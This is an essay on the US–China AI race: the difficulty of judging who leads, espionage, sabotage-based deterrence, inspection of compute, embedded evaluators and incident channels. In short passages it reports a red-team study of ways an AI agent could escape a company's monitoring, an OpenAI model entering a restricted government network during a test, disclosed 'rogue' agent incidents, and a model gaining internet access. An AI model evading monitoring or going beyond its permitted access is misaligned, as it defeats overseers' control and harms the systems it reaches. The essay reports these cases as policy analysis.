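Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's office for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute tested it together and found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models at hacking tasks such as developing exploits (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

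Other estimates of the gap are much smaller. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, says Chinese AI is only a few months behind. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping to build American companies' businesses in China, puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months (*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*).

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks that it chose itself. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. A reader could use the first number to argue that China had caught up and the last to argue that it had not. Graylin cites a ranking of the most-used models in which four of the top six were Chinese in April 2026, but he also says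 that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much, so price explains part of their popularity.

Converting scores into months adds another difficulty, because the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the length of the longest task AI can complete doubles every eight months. A country eight months behind can then do tasks half as long as the leader's. If the length instead doubles every four months, a country eight months behind can do tasks only a quarter as long.

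Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, complicates the comparison further because it can give a weaker developer some of a stronger one's abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at stopping the practice (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). If so, tests of a Chinese model partly measure abilities its developer took from other models, and overstate what the developer could do alone. Graylin answers that most laboratories distill one another's models, and that American companies notice Chinese users doing it only because the American models run on the companies' own servers. An American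 who downloads a Chinese model can distill it without the Chinese developer seeing.

Both governments have an interest in the U.S. government's test result for DeepSeek's model. An American agency may prefer to report an American lead, and Graylin, who wants narrower export controls, has reason to stress how quickly China is catching up. But any laboratory that doubts the result can download the model and run its own tests. In 1961, American analysts disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and it was very unlikely to let them inspect its missiles to settle the question.

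### What stays inside the laboratory

A released model shows only the minimum a company can do, because the company may have a stronger one that it is still testing, thinks too dangerous to sell, or wants to keep for its own research. Outsiders can estimate a loose upper limit from compute, since a company with few chips would struggle to train a model that needs many more. Secrets also leak. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorized people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and that someone at the company had accidentally leaked the source code of another product.

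New training methods are hard to see in advance because they may need no new buildings. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, largely because the company had trained it so cheaply. Graylin says that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations beforehand. Chinese laboratories usually publish their methods when they release a model, so such surprises have tended to be short-lived, but the laboratories don't have to keep publishing.

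Leaks can fill some of the gaps. The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors covered DeepSeek's computing equipment and how it trains its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares some of these statements with technical papers and supply-chain data. It also examines a claim by Meituan, another Chinese company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Such checks can expose an impossible claim, but they can't show whether Liang left something out.

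A satellite also cannot show what the chips are doing. The same data center can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and its owner can switch between them without changing the building. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud providers, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. The distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the U.S. government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to verify their customers' identities.

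The split between research and products matters a great deal to anyone worried about self-improving AI, but from above, a company that devoted half its chips to research could look exactly like one that devoted a tenth. Germ laboratories posed much the same problem, though it may be worse with AI. A laboratory that switches from making vaccines to making weapons eventually has to grow far more bacteria than any vaccine needs, while a data center that switches from serving customers to doing research may use no more electricity than before.

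This uncertainty makes it hard to judge who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that analysts can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. They worry that two governments could each expect to win a war.

Some people already reason about Chinese AI the way Soviet officers reasoned about Fort Detrick. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an online essay by a non-specialist, suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing could conceal a project to build AGI. The essay reports no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that if the Communist Party had such a program, "it would seek to conceal any evidence." On its own, that claim makes the theory impossible to disprove. But the essay also says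 that such a program would need a massive campus, which would need massive cooling. If images of the site continue to show no large chillers, the theory in its original form becomes much less likely, and a believer would have to propose a smaller or more scattered program instead.

### Spying on AI companies

Governments use spying to try to learn what satellites and tests cannot show. On 8 September 2026 Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that competing with China required different intelligence targets, because much of the relevant information was in the private sector (MeriTalk). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Ellis had described information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies as a legitimate intelligence target, and that the New York Times had called such openness rare (Global Times' *CIA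 seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026)).

China spies on American companies too. On 5 December 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe broadly confirmed that a Chinese businesswoman suspected of stealing secrets from Nvidia had ties to Chinese intelligence (Political Wire, *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties*, 2026, quoting the New York Times). Three months earlier, the NSA, the FBI and the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA had warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

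A good source inside a company could reveal what satellite images cannot show. An engineer would know whether a stronger model existed, and an accountant might know how much compute went to research. If that source reported that there was no secret project, a government might decide not to start its own.

But spying can also make a rival more afraid, because the rival can't tell whether a spy wants to watch its progress or copy it. Ellis has made this harder for Chinese officials to judge. In 2025 he said the CIA's top priority was China, especially helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas such as AI and chips (Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025)). An official in Beijing who read both statements could reasonably see American spying as part of the race. His September remarks increased tension before a planned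 meeting of the two countries' leaders, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026).

Observers can also read too much into evidence of theft. Stealing chip designs shows that the thief wants better chips and probably cannot yet make them, but it is little help in judging whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence. At a House hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described Chinese theft as a campaign that had driven the country's military and economic rise. John Yang, who leads an Asian American civil rights group, agreed with other witnesses that Beijing's spying needed checking but asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

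Global Times accuses the CIA of inflating the Chinese threat to win money and new missions. Spy agencies do have that incentive, and the GRU's exaggerated reports on American strength show that it can distort intelligence. But Global Times is not a neutral source. In the same article, it repeats the Ministry of State Security's claim to have dealt the CIA's networks in China a "fatal blow." If that is even partly true, the United States has fewer sources who could correct a mistaken suspicion.

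The rival may also feed a spy false information, as the FBI and the Army did when they told Moscow about a program that did not exist. An AI laboratory might have more reason to understate its progress, to avoid provoking a response.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that depends on seeing what a rival is doing. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, by cyberattack at first and by force if necessary. Each state would expect this, so neither would make the attempt.

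The threat works only if a state can tell when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often could not. Counting chips and data centers may miss a breakthrough in algorithms, as happened with R1. A rapid breakthrough could be over before the evidence reached anyone able to act. The work is spread over many companies and sites, and the spying needed to follow it would alarm the other side. A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a harmless project. In one hypothetical from the article, American officials notice a Chinese stockpile of chips and prepare to sabotage it, but China had bought the chips for a national cloud service.

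Higher stakes make a government more likely to attack a rival that has no secret program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation for an attack would do a government 10 units of harm, and that letting a rival reach superintelligence first would do it 100. Attacking is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival is about to succeed is above 10 percent. If the rival's success would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Even a very reliable search can leave a suspicion of about 5 percent, so a government facing the higher stakes might attack after a careful search had found nothing.

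*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. It says that states must learn to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use" so that they don't attack data centers that merely serve consumers, and it recommends better communication and verification between rivals. It also points to the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's project. It suggests that AI tools could help with verification if advanced AI comes to need less compute and fewer large sites. AI Frontiers replies that these tools do not exist and may not arrive in time.

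The strength of the objection depends mostly on how much compute superintelligence would take. If it would take the largest data centers in the world, both governments could find them, and the threat to destroy them would be fairly credible. R1 was cheap, but it only roughly matched American models, so it does not show that superintelligence would take less. If a clever method on a modest number of chips would be enough, outsiders would probably see nothing until it was too late. Even if the largest data centers were needed, outsiders would still have to guess whether a given one was training a superintelligence or running a chatbot.

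One side may also be able to see more of its rival's work than the other. According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. If so, deterrence would be least reliable when Washington was judging Beijing's AI work, although the open release of Chinese models makes up for some of the difference.

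### Which false beliefs could outside evidence refute?

Outside evidence could refute a belief about something very large. If an American senator claimed that China had secretly built a data center to match Colossus 2, or that Huawei was secretly making as many AI chips as Nvidia, a private research group could show that the claim was almost certainly false. Chinese analysts could do the same for a rumor of a giant American government site, probably more easily, since American permits are often public. Either side could also disprove a claim that one released model was better than another by testing both.

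American belief in a missile gap collapsed when analysts got better evidence about the number of Soviet launchers. A similar mistaken belief about a rival's chips or data centers should be easier to correct, because the evidence no longer has to come from a secret agency, and skeptics in Congress or the press can check it.

A belief about a smaller secret is much harder to refute. Satellites could not rule out a hidden site with 50,000 chips, and testing could not rule out a stronger model that a company had never released, though compute would limit how much stronger it was likely to be.

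Outside evidence would be least able to disprove a claim that a government is running a secret project inside a company's ordinary data centers. Everyone could see the buildings and agree that they contain AI chips, but still disagree about what some of the chips were doing, and for whom. Soviet officials made a very similar claim when they said that American germ weapons work had moved into universities and drug companies. Photographs of Fort Detrick could not have disproved it, because someone would have had to go inside the companies to check.

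## Which corrections would carry over to AI?

If a government suspects that a rival has hidden a project inside a company, only someone inside the company could settle the question, and the rival must consent to letting anyone in. Several measures that might have corrected the Soviet belief needed this kind of consent. Others, such as a rule against planting false reports, needed only a decision in Washington.

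The table ranks seven measures by how well they would transfer to AI. The ranking is a judgment, and the first two measures rank highest partly because they require little. Inspection would do the most good if governments could agree on it.

| Rank | Measure | What it would reveal | Main cost | Who could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule against planting false evidence of a secret program | Nothing new, but it keeps false reports out of a rival's files | Giving up one kind of deception | Any government could break it secretly |
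| 2 | Competing analysis and protected dissent | Weak points in a government's own evidence | Staff time and some delay | Leaders who pick the dissenters |
| 3 | Agreed inspection of large data centers | How much compute a country has, and roughly what it is for | Trade and military secrets | A government with a small hidden site |
| 4 | Outside evaluators inside companies | What a company is building and how it uses its own models | Company secrets | A company that hides a project from them |
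| 5 | Dialogue and an incident channel | Whatever the other government chooses to tell | Very little | Either government |
| 6 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | A company's stated practices and admitted failures | Embarrassment, and some help to competitors | Any company that leaves things out |
| 7 | Public renunciation or a pause | Stated intentions | Possibly the lead | Almost anyone, unless large sites visibly shut down |

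### A rule against planting false evidence

After 1969 the FBI and the Army told Moscow that a program was continuing when it had ended. A spy agency that wanted Beijing to waste money on AI could similarly have a double agent pass on plans for a huge government laboratory that did not exist. Chinese officials who believed the plans would have a reason to build a real laboratory, and Americans who later discovered it would take it as proof that Beijing had been racing all along.

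The rule would forbid any agency to give a foreign government false evidence that the agency's own country was secretly developing advanced AI. It could still allow decoys that protect real secrets, such as fake files left on a server to catch hackers. Henry Kissinger's committee on covert operations did not oversee everything the FBI did, which may be why he missed the earlier deception. The rule would therefore have to cover every agency and any company helping one.

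Beijing could not check that Washington was keeping the rule, but this matters less than it would for a treaty, because the rule helps even if the other side has never heard of it. A bigger weakness is that it addresses only one source of false beliefs. Soviet officials had many other reasons to distrust Nixon, and American and Chinese suspicions about each other's AI rest mostly on public statements, spending and espionage.

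### Competing analysis and protected dissent

Soviet leaders learned about American weapons from their General Staff, which both defined the threats and chose the Soviet weapons. The United States now has a milder version of this problem, because Jay Clayton, who runs the Super Intelligence Force, also oversees the agencies that judge how far ahead the country is in AI. Nobody has shown that this arrangement has slanted an estimate, but an analyst who concluded that Beijing had no AGI program would weaken the case for Clayton's job running the force.

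One remedy is to have analysts outside the military write the estimates of Chinese AI, and to print any agency's disagreement beside the main judgment. American intelligence estimates have long included such dissents. The 1961 missile estimate included the Air Force's dissent alongside the lower figure it disputed. In October 2002, a joint estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the text, but the United States still invaded five months later. Printed dissent can help leaders notice a mistake, but they may have other reasons for acting.

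Competing analysis can also strengthen a mistake. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet aims. The organizers had picked people who already thought the agency underestimated the Soviet threat. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternative View* (1976), Team B observed that nobody had found a deployed Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have one anyway. The Soviet officers who toured Fort Detrick in 1991 reasoned about its empty buildings in much the same way.

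A fairer exercise would assign one team to argue that the rival has a hidden program and another to argue that it does not. Both teams would write down in advance which findings would change their minds, which Soviet officials who suspected American contractors never did.

The measure reveals nothing to the rival, so it poses no security risk and needs no agreement. It would also carry over to AI almost unchanged, because it concerns how people weigh evidence on any subject. But it corrects only the beliefs of the government that adopts it. It is unclear whether a Chinese intelligence analyst could safely tell superiors that American talk of superintelligence was mostly salesmanship, although Chinese scholars have published milder versions of that argument.

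### The transparency-security trade-off

Inspection could do much more to correct mistaken beliefs, but governments have much stronger reasons to refuse it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why rivals sign so few arms control agreements when arms races cost so much. As Katzke and Futerman summarize their answer, an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

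Each side will accept limits only if it can inspect the other closely enough to catch cheating, and it will refuse any inspection of itself that would help the other defeat it. If every inspection close enough to catch cheating would also give the inspector that kind of help, the two sides will not agree, even if both would prefer to stop racing.

The earlier worked example shows how this could happen with AI. The government there held back only if it put the chance of a secret rival project below one third. Suppose an official puts that chance at 50 percent, and counting the chips in a company's buildings would expose a hidden project only 20 percent of the time. If inspectors count the chips and find nothing, the official's estimate falls only to 44 percent. Reading the company's training records might expose a project 80 percent of the time, and finding nothing there would lower the estimate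 to 17 percent. But the records would also show the inspectors methods that took the company years to develop. If the rival allows only the counting, the official still races.

Vaynman and a co-author, Tristan Volpe, later argued that the trade-off depends on two features of a technology. The first is how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because they have to look more closely when the uses are similar. The second is how deeply it is built into the country's economy and armed forces, because close inspection of something used everywhere exposes a great deal. Germ weapons work was hard to tell from civilian biology, and inspections risked exposing more once Russian suspicions had moved to drug companies such as Pfizer. General-purpose AI has both problems, and Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work.

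Katzke and Futerman think an agreement limited to superintelligence has better prospects. Developing it would take the largest data centers, which inspectors could tell apart from most civilian computing, and no economy would yet depend on it. Governments could also keep military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit. Katzke and Futerman concede that their argument would weaken if developers could train such a system across scattered sites or with much less compute. Self-improving AI may already weaken the argument, because a company would probably pursue it with the same chips, staff and code that it uses for commercial products, so inspectors would have to examine those products too.

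Negotiators have sometimes eased the trade-off by finding one narrow thing to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two looked identical from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent measurement that could reveal harmful behavior in advance. That is a fair claim about a model's behavior, but inspectors can measure physical properties of the compute used to train it, and most proposals for checking AI agreements rely on such measurements.

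### What inspectors of compute could find

The proposals are designed to reveal as little as possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest groups of chips, and then only a few chips or racks chosen at random, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds security cameras, records from companies that supply data centers, and checks of building designs, a practice borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would use the design checks to look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

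Another idea is to restrict how fast chips in different machines can exchange data. Chips with slow connections can still be used to answer users' questions but are poor at training a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this promising but lists many drawbacks. A determined government might split a training run across many smaller sites, and better ways to do this could force inspectors to watch data centers with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

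All of these checks work at sites that inspectors know about. The methods for finding undeclared sites have limits, which their proponents acknowledge fairly openly.

| Method | What it might find | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | Could miss a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips |
| Records of chip sales | Chips with no known owner | About a million chips remain unaccounted for |
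| Inspecting factories that use a lot of power | Chips hidden behind a factory's electricity meter | A 150-megawatt factory could hide about 20,000 chips |
| Heat sensors at sea | Underwater data centers | Work only in very shallow or calm water |

*How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace most of the other 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million untraced. The largest known data center holds about that many, so chip records alone could not rule out a secret site of that size. Satellites could, which is a good reason to use both methods.

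Underwater sites are a smaller worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that only an operator who cared mainly about concealment would carry them out under the sea. Few companies make the pressure vessels or lay the power cables, so watching those companies and their ships would probably work better than searching the sea.

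Hiding chips on land looks easier. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers someone in the United States who places chips inside a large factory so that their power use blends into the factory's own. A group of 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts, which could go unnoticed at a site that uses 150. The paper estimates how many random inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such group within two years. It uses two years because AI methods improve so fast that computing done in secret soon loses much of its value.

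As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 500 factories are large enough to hide chips. If only one does, inspectors must visit 475 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If ten do, about 130 visits are enough, because inspectors need to find only one. Scattering the chips therefore makes the cheating easier to detect. But smaller groups of chips can also hide in smaller factories, which are more numerous, so inspectors would have more sites to check.

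The same paper gives a rule for how likely detection must be to deter cheating. A rational government cheats only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough, but if the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90 percent. Deterring governments that expect superintelligence to settle their rivalry for good would therefore require extremely reliable inspections.

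Katzke and Futerman argue instead that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their Stag Hunt, building superintelligence alone is worse for a country than mutual restraint, so neither side gains by cheating, and each needs only moderate confidence that the other will hold back. The two arguments rest on different assumptions about what winning would be worth, and no inspection technology can settle which is right. If officials in Washington or Beijing see winning as a prize, moderate confidence will not be enough for them.

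People may be better than instruments at exposing secret projects. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five international security agreements. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ program. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspections then found the country in breach of its obligations. Several AI proposals therefore include protection for whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, discusses making AI whistleblowing legal grounds for claiming persecution, which could help an informant win asylum abroad.

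Whistleblowers can more easily show that a secret program exists than that none does. Their silence is reassuring only if someone who knew about a program would probably have spoken. Protecting whistleblowers makes their silence stronger evidence that there is no program, so a government falsely suspected of hiding one would benefit from protecting them. This would work better for the United States than for China, because a rival would expect people in China to stay silent whether or not there was anything to report.

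Scientific publications are another source of information, since an expert who suddenly stops publishing may have moved to secret work. The IAEA already collects open nuclear research for this reason, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests doing the same for AI. But the paper warns that AI research is harder to detect than earlier weapons work because it needs relatively few chips.

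Inspections could also help spies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that an inspector who came to count chips might learn what security systems protect the building. If the two rivals designed the monitoring equipment together, one might build in a secret weakness that let it fake compliance. The draft treaty would partly address these risks by having the United States and China each run their own verification alongside the international body, so that each could trust its own instruments.

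Political disputes over other issues can end inspections that work well. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States inspected each other's nuclear forces for years. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise end any inspections of Chinese and American data centers, just when each side would be most ready to suspect the other of hiding dangerous AI work.

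### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside American AI companies, though not on behalf of foreign governments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside OpenAI within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

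These evaluators might see things that satellites can't, such as how much compute goes to research and whether the company has a stronger model than it has released. Soviet officials had no such source on American drug companies, but if someone in Beijing believed that OpenAI was hosting a secret government project, an embedded evaluator would be one of the few outsiders who might know whether it was.

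The evaluators have shown some independence. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by METR, reported several ways an AI agent could have escaped the company's monitoring. METR also said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. An evaluator that only repeated the companies' claims would be unlikely to publish such findings, and Chinese officials can read them.

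Even so, a foreign government would have good reasons for doubt. METR is an American organization, and the companies decide the terms of its access. A classified project could be closed to METR's staff, and American law might forbid anyone who knew of it to say so. The Chinese government would probably assume that any evaluator working in China faced similar limits, because it would not allow one there that it could not control.

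Distrust of this kind makes a clean report much less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest evaluator would notice and report a secret project 60 percent of the time. If an official initially sees a 50 percent chance that a project exists and trusts the evaluator completely, a clean report lowers that estimate to about 29 percent, which is below the one-third threshold. If the official thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator would cover up a project, the same report lowers the estimate only to about 41 percent.

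Bringing in evaluators from other countries might help, but it would run into the transparency-security trade-off that already applies inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If the company is unwilling to show this evidence to its American competitors, it is very unlikely to show it to a Chinese inspector.

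In a realistic version, the evaluators would answer one narrow question, such as whether the company is doing undisclosed large-scale AI training for a government. They would need wide access to answer it, but could publish the answer in a single sentence. The company could hardly object that the sentence revealed a method, although its government might object if the answer was yes.

### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

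The first official American and Chinese talks devoted to AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

The United States and China tried again in September 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported beforehand that the United States wanted to discuss jointly monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Meanwhile, Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed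 up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two announcements used different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called it "artificial intelligence" throughout. This difference does no harm by itself, but the two governments will need to agree on what an "AI incident" is, which is much harder.

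On 10 November, Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

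Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks mentioned the agreement. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the military understanding, but officials in Beijing may have found the two harder to separate.

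The incident channel could correct an urgent kind of false belief, that an AI accident was a deliberate attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal test. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear about it until September. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing would have had three months to wonder whether Washington had sent it. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria for alerts, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

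A belief in a secret program is different, because a government that had such a program would not use the channel to announce it. The channel would be more useful if either side could ask questions through it. A general question can be answered vaguely, as Gorbachev's reply to Margaret Thatcher in 1990 shows. A question about the purpose of a particular new building would be harder to dodge, and a false answer would be riskier because satellites, leaks or a defector might later expose it.

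The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington policy institute, urged both governments to extend the talks to slowing the most advanced AI development. The Carnegie Endowment opposes a broad bargain and any deal that would relax chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, arguing that Washington was right to reject such a deal in 2024. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, so the United States shapes much of the discussion.

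The channel ranks below inspection and embedded evaluators because each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it. But it costs almost nothing, and both governments have already agreed to it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that September's summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so for now the channel and the dialogue are most of what exists.

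### Published frameworks, incident reports and pauses

American law now requires some openness. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. A safety framework describes how a company intends to manage severe risks, so it resembles Nixon's announcement renouncing biological weapons more than the destruction of the stockpiles. A suspicious official in Beijing would expect a secret project to ignore the public framework.

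Incident reports are better evidence because a company trying to look harmless would prefer to keep them private. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), and these reports reveal something about what its unreleased systems can do. But a company can admit many small failures and leave out a large secret. A true admission of misconduct can also feed the suspicion that there is more to find, as happened with the CIA's shellfish toxin.

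The closest equivalent to Nixon's renunciation would be a public promise not to build superintelligence, or a pause in development. Nixon could destroy weapons in front of reporters. A company could delete a dangerous model in public, but nobody could be sure that it had not kept a copy. The chips would also remain, so engineers could soon start again.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. Outsiders learned of this only because the company disclosed it. During such a pause, a data center can keep serving customers and look much the same from above.

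A pause is the weakest measure in the table, but it would be one of the most convincing if the company switched off whole buildings. Satellite images show when cooling fans stop, and idle chips lose value every month, so faking a long pause would be expensive for a government planning to race. Such a government could still carry on at a hidden site, but only on a much smaller scale. Shutting down whole buildings would also be the most expensive measure, and no government has proposed doing it alone.

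### Objections

The Biological Weapons Convention defined an offense, but no AI treaty does, so a giant secret training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would not be illegal. For now, this rules out treaty inspections of compute, because there is no limit to check compliance against. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add limits because he wanted to preserve the American lead. However, voluntary openness may be easier before a ban than after one. Moscow refused inspections partly because they would have exposed a breach of the treaty, whereas a country that disclosed a large AI project today would not be admitting to a violation.

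A second objection is that private companies do most AI development. They have at least as many trade secrets to lose as the American drug companies that lobbied against inspections in the 1990s. Anthropic and OpenAI did invite inspectors, but the drug companies faced inspectors they had not chosen. Companies will accept a good deal of scrutiny when they control the terms, but that control makes a rival government doubt the results. A government can also make promises only about what it controls, and the US government cannot easily speak for companies that compete with one another and sometimes fight it in court.

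AI also changes faster than treaties can be negotiated. The IAEA settled its standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded. If secretly completed AI work loses much of its value in two years, several generations of the technology would pass before an inspection system that took thirteen years to negotiate was ready. Any fixed limit on compute would go out of date as better methods did more with fewer chips. This is a strong objection to a detailed treaty, but it hardly applies to the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on within months. Rules against false evidence and protections for dissent do not depend on the technology.

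The most troubling objection is that accurate information can make a rival speed up. In some formal models of technology races, teams take greater risks when they learn exactly how far ahead or behind they are. A Chinese official who vaguely feared falling behind could read METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, which may well be accurate, reasonably conclude that the gap was about to widen, and ask for more money.

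Evaluators would need to choose carefully what to disclose. A rival that fears a secret government project needs to know whether one exists, and an evaluator could tell it that without revealing how fast a company's models are improving. But these two kinds of information cannot always be separated. If an evaluator truthfully reported that a company had no secret project but that its ordinary commercial work was approaching self-improving AI, the report would correct one fear and confirm a worse one.
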